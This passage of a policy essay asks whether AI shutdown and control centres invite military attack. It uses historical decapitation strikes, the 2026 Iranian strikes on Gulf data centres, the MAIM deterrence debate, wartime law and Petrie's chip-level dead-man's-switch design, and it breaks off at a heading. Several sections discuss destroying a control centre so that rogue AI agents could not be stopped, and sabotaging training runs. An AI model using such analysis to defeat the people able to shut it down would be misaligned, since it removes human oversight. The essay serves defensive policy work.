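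The US Department of Defense considered Baghdad's air defences denser than those of most Eastern European cities during the Cold War, according to From Balloons to Drones, an air-power history site. Defences elsewhere in Iraq were much thinner. *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM*, from the same site, counts 58 missile batteries, concentrated around Baghdad, Basra, the northern oil fields and Iraq's Scud launch sites. The air defence system's designers had expected raids by a few dozen Israeli or Iranian aircraft, but hundreds of aircraft came on the first night of the war, 17 January 1991.

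The American-led coalition attacked every level of KARI at once. Helicopters destroyed two radar posts on the border, and stealth aircraft bombed control centres. Decoy drones then prompted Iraqi missile crews to switch on their radars, and other aircraft attacked those radars with missiles that home in on radar signals. KARI stopped working as a coordinated network within hours or days, depending on the region, and Iraq did not restore it before the war ended six weeks later.

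This is what Warden's theory of parallel attack predicts. But the guns and shoulder-fired missiles could work without KARI and kept firing. They made low flying so dangerous that the coalition sent most of its aircraft above their reach, which made its attacks less accurate. It is also unclear how much the strikes on the control centres contributed, because crews who knew that switching on a radar could get them killed had reason to leave it off, whatever their commanders wanted.

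### Hunting Saddam Hussein in 1991 and 2003

In August 1990 Warden's planning group at the Pentagon proposed Instant Thunder, a campaign meant to win the war in about a week by bombing 84 targets, most of them far from the Iraqi troops in Kuwait. Commanders kept much of the plan but added massive attacks on the Iraqi army.

Iraq's government was extremely centralized, and officers who acted without Saddam Hussein's approval risked execution. The strikes on Baghdad cut off most of its electricity and much of its telephone service. But Saddam could still order an attack on the Saudi town of Khafji at the end of January and a withdrawal from Kuwait in late February, and Iraq kept firing missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia until the last days of the war. The orders went out by buried cable, radio and courier. Saddam avoided the bunkers the coalition was bombing and moved between ordinary houses.

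The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), commissioned by the US Air Force and led by the political scientist Eliot Cohen, found that these attacks fell short of their planners' hopes because they neither overthrew Saddam nor fully cut Baghdad's links with the army. Pape was harsher, writing in 1997 that the decapitation plan had "failed completely" (quoted by brucemillerca in *Decapitation strikes*).

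Warden's defenders can reply that the coalition hardly tried. In 43 days it aimed only 330 weapons at targets in Baghdad. On 13 February two bombs hit a bunker that American planners believed was a command post, killing hundreds of civilians sheltering there, and Washington then restricted attacks on the city. The reply has some force, but most attackers who care about civilian deaths would face the same limit, since headquarters tend to be in capitals.

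In 2003 the United States tried again with better weapons. It opened the war on 20 March by bombing a farm near Baghdad where it believed Saddam was staying. On 7 April it bombed a building in the Mansour district for the same reason, but he was not at either site. Human Rights Watch counted 50 American air strikes on Iraqi leaders during the invasion, none of which killed its intended target.

Baghdad fell anyway, on 9 April, because an army had driven into the city. Iraqi officers later told American interviewers that Saddam was still giving orders as late as 2 April, and that these made things worse because he believed the advance from the south was a trick and wanted troops moved to face an attack from the west. Central command kept working while the army's ability to fight collapsed, and the army might have done better without central command.

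### Command posts in Ukraine

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine offers evidence about smaller headquarters in a war where neither side controlled the air. Russian forces seized the airfield at Chornobaivka, outside Kherson, and put headquarters and aircraft there, and Ukraine struck it more than twenty times that year. In *The Graveyard of Command Posts*, Beagle, Slider and Arrol (2023) use Chornobaivka as a warning to their own service, the US Army. Its command posts had grown large, slow to move and easy to find from their radio signals after two decades of fighting enemies who could not strike them from a distance.

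The strikes killed officers and disrupted operations around Kherson, though how long the disruption lasted is not publicly known. They did not drive the Russians out. Russia held the city until November 2022 and left after Ukrainian rockets had made the bridges supplying it unusable. Russian forces also kept returning to the same airfield, so some of their losses there came from stubbornness.

Ukraine had prepared better. It moved aircraft and air defences before the invasion, which mattered because Russia hit about three-quarters of the fixed air-defence sites within two days. Smaller units took similar precautions. *Lessons Learned from the Ukrainian Territorial Defense Forces* (Ullrich and Moriarty, 2024) summarises a Ukrainian manual on battalion command posts, whose methods rely mainly on staying undetected. *Some Lessons From Command And Control (C2) In The Russian-Ukrainian War* (Poita)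 adds that Ukrainian units could act more independently than Russian ones, and that Russia's top-down system lacked a single commander for the whole operation. Russia therefore had some of the problems that destroying command centres is meant to cause before any of its headquarters were hit.

### Iran's mosaic command

Iran spent two decades preparing for a decapitation strike, an attack meant to remove a country's leadership, before it suffered one. Planners in the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that protects the Islamic Republic and runs its missile programme, thought Saddam's army fell in under a month in 2003 because it depended on Baghdad. In 2005 they adopted what they called mosaic defence, and a few years later reorganised the IRGC to fit it.

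*Mosaic Defence* (Mohan, 2026) describes Iran's 31 provincial commands, each with its own intelligence staff, supplies, missiles and drones. Commanders have advance authority to act when they can't reach the centre, and senior posts have several successors already named. Mohan, a retired Indian air vice-marshal, found no strong public evidence that Iran had ever rehearsed the whole arrangement.

Dispersed command did not help Iran much in June 2025, when Israel opened a twelve-day war by killing senior Iranian commanders. Iran's missile attacks grew less coordinated as the war went on. In *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command*, Carvalho and Rego (2026) blame empty command posts and confusion as well as destroyed launchers. They think Iran did better in 2026 partly because it had learned from that failure and partly because it saw American forces gathering and had time to plan.

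On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the IRGC's commander, Mohammad Pakpour. Iran launched at least 20 missile barrages at Israel that day but only four in the next 24 hours. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 1, 2026* attributed the drop mainly to attacks on missile launchers and stores, and said disrupted command may also have contributed. But by mid-March Iran had fired 2,410 missiles and 3,560 drones, according to Long War Journal's *Israel shifts to hyperlocal targeting in Iran as regime military power degrades* (2026). That was about four times as many missiles and nearly five times as many drones as in the whole 2025 war.

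The government survived as well. A council had taken over Khamenei's duties by 1 March, and his son Mojtaba later became supreme leader. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 16, 2026*, Mojtaba's reported inner circle included Mohammad Ali Jafari, the general who had designed mosaic defence. On 18 March, American intelligence chief Tulsi Gabbard called the regime "intact but largely degraded" (cited in Bokhari, 2026, *Assessing Iran's Capacity Amid Decapitation and Degradation*). *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) goes further and argues that Iran came out of the fighting with more bargaining power than it had before.

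### What Iran lost in coordination and control

Units can fire independently, but overwhelming a modern air defence takes many missiles and drones arriving together. Iran's did not arrive together on the first day. At the end of March Iran was firing only a few missiles at a time, and the Institute for the Study of War judged that the killing of local commanders had made large attacks harder to organise. Iran was also losing launchers, and the Israeli military claimed that some crews were refusing to go to launch sites, according to the institute's *Iran Update Special Report, March 24, 2026*. Nobody outside Iran can say how much each of these causes contributed to the decline.

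Delegation also did not remove the need for communications. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said in the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026) that local commanders still needed some command-and-control equipment, and that missile crews might be using field telephones or messengers.

Control over escalation suffered more clearly. On 1 March a drone hit Oman, a friendly country that had often mediated for Iran. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said this "was not our choice" and described the military's units as isolated and acting on general instructions given in advance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iranian drones strike Oman oil depot despite countries' friendly relations*. Araghchi had a motive to disown the strike, but his explanation is more believable because admitting that the military's units were isolated was itself embarrassing.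 Michael Connell of the Center for Naval Analyses had warned that the reorganisation could cause unintended escalation in the Persian Gulf, according to Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026).

Within a week President Masoud Pezeshkian had ordered a halt to strikes on Gulf states unless attacks on Iran came from their territory. Drones still hit the Emirates, including Dubai's airport, and Saudi Arabia reported shooting down eight more, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Morning Special Report, March 7, 2026*. Local units may never have received the order. They may also have ignored it, since Iran's president does not command the IRGC, or they may have thought the exception applied to countries with American bases.

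Disorder among Iran's surviving leaders also slowed the country's replies to American ceasefire proposals. Officials told The New York Times that these leaders were afraid to meet in person, according to Ynet and JNS. An attacker who kills the people able to order a ceasefire may therefore have to fight longer.

Alhurra, an American-funded Arabic broadcaster, concluded that the main problem with Iran's units was that nobody could tell them to stop. Iran had given them the authority to act and lost much of its ability to stop them. Because an AI shutdown system is meant to stop AI, its designers would have to distribute the authority to stop, and their main worry would be needless shutdowns.

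### The trouble with famous cases

These cases are not a random sample. Historians write about headquarters whose loss was dramatic or whose survival was surprising, and seldom record a command post that was destroyed while a deputy took over nearby. Attackers also choose targets they think they can reach.

The most successful strikes came from forces that were winning in most other ways. The coalition that broke KARI could probably have beaten Iraq's air defences without bombing any control centres, though more slowly. In 2026 the United States and Israel had air superiority over Tehran by the second day. Germany never won control of the air over England in 1940, and its attacks on fighter control failed. These cases make it hard to tell whether hitting control centres gives an attacker air superiority, or whether the attacker needs air superiority first to hit them repeatedly before anyone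 can repair them.

An AI control centre may be an exception to that pattern, since a few saboteurs or hackers might reach it without an air force. No past case shows how such an attack would go.

### When the centre matters, and what AI shares

There are only a few cases, but it is still useful to compare how soon people in the field needed the command centre, what could replace it, and what they could do without it.

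| Case | How soon units needed the centre | Backup | Could units act alone? | What stopped, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British fighter control, 1940 | Minutes | Emergency rooms, mobile radar, observers | Poorly | Part of the control of squadrons, about a week |
| KARI, 1991 | Minutes | Little that survived the first attacks | Only as single guns and batteries | Coordinated air defence, the rest of the war |
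| Iraqi leadership, 1991 | Days | Cables, radio, couriers | Hardly | Power and telephones for weeks; orders slowed but still arrived |
| Iraqi leadership, 2003 | Days | Leaders who kept moving | Hardly | No leader killed; ground forces ended the regime in three weeks |
| Russian posts near Kherson, 2022 | Hours | Replacement staffs | Poorly | Local coordination, length unknown |
| Iran, 2026 | Hours for large attacks, otherwise days | Named successors | Yes | Large coordinated attacks and some control over targets, for weeks |

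KARI had all three weaknesses and is the only case in which the attacker permanently disabled the system. Britain's fighter control was under the same time pressure but had backups. Saddam's officers could hardly act alone, but most of their orders could wait a day for a courier.

In an emergency, AI control centres face time pressure, as KARI did. A fast-moving AI agent could do a lot of damage even within the half-hour that OpenAI gives its staff to judge an alarm. When there is no emergency, a company could probably lose its control centre for much longer without noticing much, unless its chips depended on licences that were about to expire.

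Centralized AI control systems resemble KARI even more closely in what their units can do alone. An Iranian colonel cut off from Tehran can remember his general instructions and use judgement, but a server that accepts orders only from someone with the right key can't. Technicians on site can still cut the power, so the servers don't depend entirely on central control, but the technicians would need to know that something was wrong and believe they were allowed to act.

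Designers can do more about backup than about the other conditions. A spare control centre would be cheap, although Lieu's bill does not require one. It needs a secure room, some trained people and reliable communications, whereas a spare campus needs as much electricity as a power station produces. The RAF used a village shop as a control centre, but it had the telephone lines and staff to run it.

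Secrecy also helps, as it did in 1940, but wartime planners should not count on an enemy as badly informed as the Germans were. An attacker can also choose when to strike. The coalition bombed KARI's control centres the same night it sent the aircraft KARI was supposed to stop. An enemy could likewise hit an AI control centre just as it set off the emergency the centre was meant to handle.

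## Does concentrated AI infrastructure invite attack?

Concentrated infrastructure invites attack if an enemy expects to gain more than it loses by striking. Suppose that destroying a site is worth 100 to the attacker and takes 10 in weapons, losses and effort, for a net gain of 90. If the defender spreads the same value evenly over 20 sites, each is worth only 5, so a sensible attacker would not use 10 to destroy one. But if cheap drones reduce the 10 to 1, destroying each small site yields a net gain of 4.

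| Target | Gain when a strike costs 10 | Gain when a strike costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One site worth 100 | 90 | 99 |
| One of 20 sites worth 5 each | −5 | 4 |
| All 20 small sites | −100 | 80 |

Spreading out the infrastructure removed any reason to attack at the old price, but at the new price it only lowers the attacker's possible gain from 99 to 80. It still forces the attacker to carry out 20 strikes, and the defender can start repairs before the last one.

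Real losses are not simply additive. A company with spare capacity may have little disruption when it loses its first site but go down when it loses its third, as Yandex did in October. Spare capacity is therefore a stronger deterrent to an enemy who can manage only one raid than to one who can keep raiding.

Drones have lowered the cost of an attack. A Shahed-136, the type Iran used against Amazon, costs $20,000 to $50,000 by most estimates. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi is a $30 billion project, so at those prices a thousand Shaheds would cost less than 0.2% as much. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) cites Dennis Murphy, a researcher at Georgia Tech, who thinks investors in the Gulf never properly priced in this risk.

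The easiest target may be outside the data centre. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists specialised chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers as the inputs that a country needs for AI and that an adversary could degrade. An attacker would presumably target whichever input is hardest to replace or easiest to reach, and a substation is no better protected from drones than a server hall.

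A site's construction cost is also a poor guide to what an enemy would gain by destroying it. A room where officials sign chip licences would cost little to build, but destroying it could help an enemy more than destroying any data-centre campus.

### The price of retaliation

For most attackers, weapons are a small part of the cost, and what the other side does next is a much larger one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to build AI as capable as people, includes the standard calculation for a nuclear first strike. Call the gain from a successful strike V, the chance of success π, the damage from retaliation if the strike fails D, and the cost of the strike itself I. Striking pays only if

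πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0, or equivalently V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. With a 50% chance of success, the target must be worth more than 1,020. The threshold falls to about 122 at 90%, and to 10 at 100%, as in the first example.

The risk of retaliation helps to explain why the first air strikes on data centres came during wars. In peacetime, bombing a data centre in Virginia would mean war with the United States. Iran was already under American and Israeli bombardment when it hit Amazon's sites, so it had much less to lose, though like most countries at war it still had something to lose. Ukraine began striking Russian data centres after Russia had been striking data centres in Kyiv for three months.

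A defender can try to raise D. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit in advance to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals a model's weights or attacks AI infrastructure. It calls the lack of such a strategy a significant gap. Such a threat might deter sabotage in peacetime, but the threat of more sanctions would have done little to deter Iran in March.

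### Declared targets

On 11 March 2026 Tasnim, a news agency with ties to the IRGC, published a list headed "Iran's New Targets". It covered 29 technology sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to a count that Small Wars Journal attributes to the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Adnkronos' *From Amazon to Microsoft, US Big Tech in Tehran’s crosshairs* (2026) reports that Tasnim justified the list by saying that a widening war gave Iran a wider range of legitimate targets.

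Many of the sites were offices, including Palantir's main offices and Nvidia's engineering centre in Tel Aviv (Desmarais, 2026, *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’*). Tasnim had picked most of the sites because people there developed AI or coordinated cloud services across the region. It singled out four offices of Oracle, IBM and Google for allegedly serving military organisations. This is probably the closest any belligerent has come to naming an AI control centre as a target, although nothing suggests that Iran knew which offices, if any, could stop a model.

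The threats then became more specific. On 31 March the IRGC named 18 companies that it accused of helping to plan American strikes, and said it would attack them the next day, according to Capacity's *Iran’s IRGC lists US tech firms as ‘potential targets’* (2026). On 3 April it released a video that zoomed in on the Stargate campus. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) calls this the IRGC's first threat against the campus by name. Iran said it would strike the campus if President Trump carried out his own threat to bomb Iranian power plants and desalination works. TechSpot reports that the threat also covered energy and communications sites belonging to Israel and to companies with American shareholders.

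Iran was using Stargate as a hostage, since a conditional threat gives leverage only while the target is still standing. Putting $30 billion in one place makes a site more useful to threaten for the same reason that it makes the site more useful to attack.

Iran's aims in the strikes it did carry out are less clear. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests that Iran may have wanted to scare investors away from America's Gulf allies, to damage or learn about military capabilities, or to disrupt ordinary life. It says Iran is highly unlikely to have known whether the buildings held any American or Israeli military work. If so, moving military systems elsewhere would not have protected the buildings. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, agrees that Iran wanted to create hesitation about the Emirates' AI plans, but thinks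 it failed.

China has published nothing comparable to Tasnim's list, but its military theorists have written for years about how to attack an opponent's systems. Jeffrey Engstrom of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, surveyed this literature in *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018). Chinese officers describe modern war as a contest between networks of sensors, headquarters, weapons and supplies. They aim to paralyse the enemy's network by cutting its flow of information, destroying its essential parts, breaking the links between them and increasing the time it needs to find and hit a target.

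The idea is close to Warden's theory, under which a control centre that many military AI systems depended on would be an obvious target, because losing it would affect them all at once. But the theory concerns forces already at war, so it is weak evidence that China would start a war by attacking a commercial AI company.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The strikes of 2026 came in wars that had begun for other reasons, but a rival's AI could itself become the reason to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will threaten such attacks and proposes turning the threat into a stable arrangement. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Californian nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran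 the data company Scale AI at the time.

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. If only one state had it, that state might develop weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear forces. It might also lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals would be in danger either way, so they would try to disable the project before it was finished.

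Hendrycks worries most about what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that America or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close.

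A state would begin with espionage, to learn what its rival was building. It would then turn to covert sabotage, such as bribing an insider or spoiling a training run so that the model performed badly. If that failed, the state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the early steps would usually be enough. Escalating gradually also gives the other side several chances to stop.

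The arrangement depends on data centres staying easy to damage. If America began moving its most advanced project into a mountain, China would have to consider striking before the move was finished. As long as the project stays exposed, China can wait, because it could still stop the project later. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the arrangement to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that neither would feel safe enough to attack. They also propose putting data centres far from cities, so that bombing one would kill fewer people.

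A defender who follows this reasoning would leave a point of failure in its own compute. The reasoning doesn't extend to the control centre. A state that bombs its rival's chips to stop a dangerous project should want the rival's off switch to work, since a working switch would make the bombing unnecessary. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the possibility of joint off switches. These would be safer than missiles, though anyone who wanted the project to continue would then have a reason to attack them.

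### Would a rival know when to strike?

MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty on gathering chips, shares the fear of superintelligence but doubts that MAIM would work. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a ban on recursion would take effect too late and be hard to monitor. A company can automate its research gradually, with no single step big enough to justify an attack. The same model that writes ordinary software can also help design its successor. Foreign spies would know less than the developers, who themselves have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do.

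Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the power grid.

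The grid is an awkward comparison because a blackout is obvious to everyone, while a recursion would look from outside like ordinary heavy electricity use at a data centre. Jason Ross Arnold makes this argument in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say it would do so in any race to superintelligence. They hope the threat of sabotage would push rivals into accepting inspections. MIRI considers this circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

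### Would sabotage stop the project?

Sabotage may only delay a project, because engineers can resume training from the last good copy of a model. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI's analyst had seen, America and China constantly sabotaged each other's projects, and neither stopped.

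Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is persuasive if the attacker wants to end a country's AI development. Interrupting one training run at one campus would require hitting far fewer targets, provided the attacker knew which campus.

A state might also continue its AI programme despite the threat of attack. In an earlier critique, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, pointed out that a state that stops voluntarily loses its programme, just as it would in a successful attack, so it may as well keep going and hope to avoid one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful, because protecting a project takes money and time away from research, and because threats aimed at the riskiest methods would encourage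 safer ones. They thus concede that MAIM might slow a determined state without stopping it. But if the two sides are only months apart, a delay of a few months could be enough to keep either from getting far ahead.

### The pressure to strike first

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM would make both sides close to paranoid. Whoever reached superintelligence might be able to block any later attack, so a rival that waited for certainty could wait too long. MAIM relies on the ability to strike first. Mazarr argues that peace in the Cold War rested on the opposite condition, that neither side could disarm the other because each kept enough weapons to retaliate after being hit.

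Better security could make an attack more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat. The early steps that are supposed to give everyone time to back down would be gone, and the first real attack could risk nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from building superintelligence. They think states will be tempted to attack anyway, and that it is better to agree beforehand on which acts provoke which responses. MAIM also doesn't depend on retaliation, or even on knowing who carried out the sabotage, so they think comparisons with nuclear deterrence are misplaced. This answers the complaint that MAIM is unlike nuclear deterrence, but doesn't address the concern that it rewards whoever moves first.

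Much of the disagreement is about how quickly superintelligence would arrive. If it came suddenly, missing one chance to attack could be fatal, and Hendrycks would have a strong case for keeping that option open. Mazarr expects many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. If progress were that gradual, no single moment would justify starting a war, and preparing to start one would only add to the danger.

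Several writers have since proposed nearly the reverse of MAIM. Mazarr wants the United States and China to hide, disperse and defend their AI systems so that an attack would achieve little, and to promise not to attack each other's AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure resilient. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at how America could reassure rivals that it would not use a decisive lead against them, so that they would have less to gain by attacking.

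Protecting the control centre is easiest to reconcile with both schools. A spare control centre preserves the possibility of stopping a superintelligence without helping anyone finish one out of reach of attack. A nervous rival might see a spare campus as preparation for a race, because it could help someone do that.

### Why attack a shutdown centre?

An enemy who wants to disable an AI system would normally attack its compute. Destroying the control centre would disable the system only if it has a dead-man's switch, which shuts it down when it loses contact with the centre. If the system shuts down only on command, the strike would leave it running and remove its owner's means of restraining it.

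An attacker might destroy an opponent's control centre so that nobody could halt the opponent's AI agents in time. The attacker might corrupt the agents first, or simply expect them to malfunction under the strain of war. This plan is more attractive if the opponent has no other quick way to stop them. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut power to a runaway system quickly enough. In two recent cases, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Technicians might still be able to stop the machines by hand if they knew which ones to shut down.

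The attacker would take a large risk, because software that escapes its owner's control could spread beyond the owner's country. A government would have little reason to attack unless it was confident it could contain the damage or expected to lose everything anyway.

A country might also attack to prevent a shutdown that would hurt it. Suppose its hospitals and army run on models that a wartime enemy can switch off. Destroying the enemy's control centre could keep those models running if they need no further permission. But if they depend on licences signed there, destroying it would be a disaster because the country would cut off its own supply, so it would do better to steal the signing keys.

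### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

The law of armed conflict applies equally to the side that started a war and the side defending itself. It permits attacks on military objectives but not on civilian objects. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies the two-part test for military objectives to data centres. The site must make an effective contribution to military action through its current or planned use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

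An Amazon building becomes a target only if that particular building serves the military, even if Amazon has a contract with the Pentagon. Storing intelligence, helping to plan operations or running military AI would count. Keeping personnel files on park rangers would not. Having trained a military model in the past would not count either, if the site no longer does any work for it.

The prevailing view is that an attacker must treat a building as civilian in cases of doubt. Iran said it struck Amazon's sites to find out how far they supported enemy forces, but an attacker has to establish that before firing. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if no military was using the sites or almost certain to use them, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether any was.

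Once a data centre has some military use, the whole building generally becomes a military objective. The attacker must still call off the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Governments disagree about what counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel do not count damage to civilian parts of a building that an attacker cannot hit separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must count it, including damage to servers that it can identify as purely civilian.

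Harm to people outside the building counts if it is foreseeable and physical. Patients who would die because a hospital lost its records count, but people who cannot reach their bank accounts for a day do not, unless they go hungry as a result. It is unsettled whether it counts as harm when a computer system stops working without physical damage. These rules leave out most of what people in the Gulf experienced in March.

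Backups also affect whether an attack is lawful. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, argues in *Clouds of war* (2026) that attacking a data centre can offer a definite military advantage even if copies exist elsewhere. Just Security agrees that the centre can still be a lawful target, but adds that copies reduce the advantage, so the same civilian harm is more likely to be excessive. Spreading military work over many sites can therefore make each one less rewarding to attack and harder to attack lawfully. It also turns more buildings into possible targets, some perhaps in neutral countries, where UNIDIR warns that strikes could widen a war.

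Governments have a duty to protect their civilians by keeping military work separate from civilian systems where they can. The self-contained data centres that Amazon already builds for the Pentagon make this separation possible.

By the same test, a control centre that licensed or supervised an army's AI would almost certainly be a lawful target, but one that could only shut down a civilian chatbot would not be. Many centres would probably do both jobs, since the same companies serve military and civilian customers.

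### Could the protection for dams and nuclear plants extend to AI?

Article 56 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions gives extra protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. It prohibits attacking them, even when they are military objectives, if the attack could release dangerous forces, such as floodwater or radiation, and cause severe civilian losses. A shutdown centre that was restraining a dangerous AI system might seem to deserve the same protection.

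The wording doesn't allow it under Article 56, which covers only the three kinds of installation it names. Even uranium enrichment plants fall outside it, because they do not generate electricity. The United States, Israel and Iran have also never joined the protocol. Ordinary proportionality still applies. An attacker who could foresee that destroying a control centre would let an AI system kill people would have to count those deaths, but they would be hard for anyone outside the company to foresee.

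States could write a new rule, and Article 56 urges them to agree on further protection for objects containing dangerous forces. But nobody can calculate what an unsupervised AI system would do the way engineers can calculate which valley will flood if a dam breaks. A government could exploit that uncertainty by declaring its military AI too dangerous to disturb.

The rule would also reward poor design, because it would protect a centre whose loss leaves a dangerous system running but not one whose loss stops the system safely. Drafters could avoid this by protecting any centre used only to stop AI, whatever happens when it is lost. To qualify, its owner would have to keep military supervision and licensing somewhere else.

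### A pledge like India and Pakistan's

India and Pakistan, though enemies, signed an agreement on 31 December 1988 not to destroy or damage each other's nuclear installations, or help anyone else to do so. In the 1980s Pakistan had feared that India would bomb its nuclear facilities, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The agreement took effect in 1991, and every January since 1992 each country has given the other a list of its sites with their latitude and longitude.

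The agreement is very short and has no inspections or penalties. Each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. It has still survived the Kargil war of 1999 and the exchange of air and missile strikes in May 2025, and the two governments swapped lists again in January 2026. Neither country is confirmed to have attacked a listed site. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the agreement prevented attacks, since bombing a reactor could spread radiation over the attacker's own territory and both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

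That natural restraint does not protect ordinary data centres. Ukraine suffered no fallout when it hit Yandex, and it gained a great deal. A general promise to spare data centres would require each side to give up a useful wartime target, one that may be running the other side's weapons. It would also rule out the attacks MAIM depends on. Mazarr wants Washington and Beijing to make such a promise, but says it could not work by itself because they trust each other too little.

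A promise to spare only shutdown centres is more likely to work. An attacker would gain little by destroying a site that only shuts down AI, and could be harmed by AI that the site would have stopped. India and Pakistan's lists of nuclear sites would be a poor model, though, because reactors are hard to hide and listing them reveals little, whereas a control centre is safest when the enemy doesn't know where it is. Governments could keep the main site secret and declare a second one, with its own staff and keys, that both sides promised not to attack. An enemy that broke the promise would then know only the second site's location.

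The South Asian agreement covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of radioactive material, but not the headquarters that control nuclear weapons. In May 2025 India struck Nur Khan air base, close to the organisation that oversees Pakistan's arsenal, without violating the agreement. An AI agreement modelled on this one would protect the machines but not the people able to stop them.

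## If the control centre is lost, do AI systems stop or keep running?

AI systems built to shut down on command keep running because nobody can order them to stop. Those with a dead-man's switch stop once their permission to run expires. Many trains have a simple version that applies the brakes if the driver lets go of a handle.

A train is usually safe once it has stopped, but a country at war may not be safe if its AI systems stop. If AI helps to run its air defences and hospitals, the country would want those systems to keep running after a strike on the control centre. But it would want any AI agent that was attacking other computers to stop. Both kinds of system could be running in the same building on the same kind of chip.

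The company procedures Axios described and the orders in Lieu's bill all depend on someone giving a shutdown command. After a strike on the control centre, faults would build up without engineers to fix them, but nobody could rely on those faults to stop a dangerous system. The autonomous shutdown OpenAI hopes to build could be a partial exception, because a monitor in the same data centre as the agents might still stop them after an attack cut off the staff.

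### The case for permission that expires

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that a licence with a time limit is the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a stop order. An enemy could also block the order by cutting the right cables. If the chip needs a current licence to run, blocking its messages makes it stop when the licence expires.

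This argument is strongest for chips whose owners don't want to stop, such as smugglers or a government that is breaking a treaty. A law-abiding US company would switch off its own machines if the Secretary of Homeland Security asked, so a dead-man's switch helps mainly when nobody can reach the company, and it gives an enemy a new way to turn the machines off.

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, separates the slow work of reviewing a system and signing its licence from the fast work of checking each use against that licence, which the chip does itself. The chip can therefore run the model without contacting the control centre until the licence expires. Losing the centre would change nothing at first, and how soon the chips stopped would depend mostly on how long their licences lasted.

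### How Petrie's off-switch would work

James Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, set out a detailed design for a dead-man's switch inside an AI chip. It works in five steps:

1. The chip generates a long random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authorizer. This could be a national regulator or a group of countries that have signed a treaty.
2. If the authorizer approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
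3. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built into its circuits. If the signature is genuine, the chip's allowance rises by a set amount.
4. Each operation that the chip performs uses up one unit of the allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops working until a new licence arrives.

The random number ensures that each licence works only once. Petrie would put thousands of these locks in every chip. Each would have its own random number and allowance, and would control a small but essential job such as addition or the routing of data. One lock needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up only about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. The bigger drawbacks are the time needed to design and manufacture new chips, and the risk that a flaw in the locks would block legitimate work.

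### Has anyone built one?

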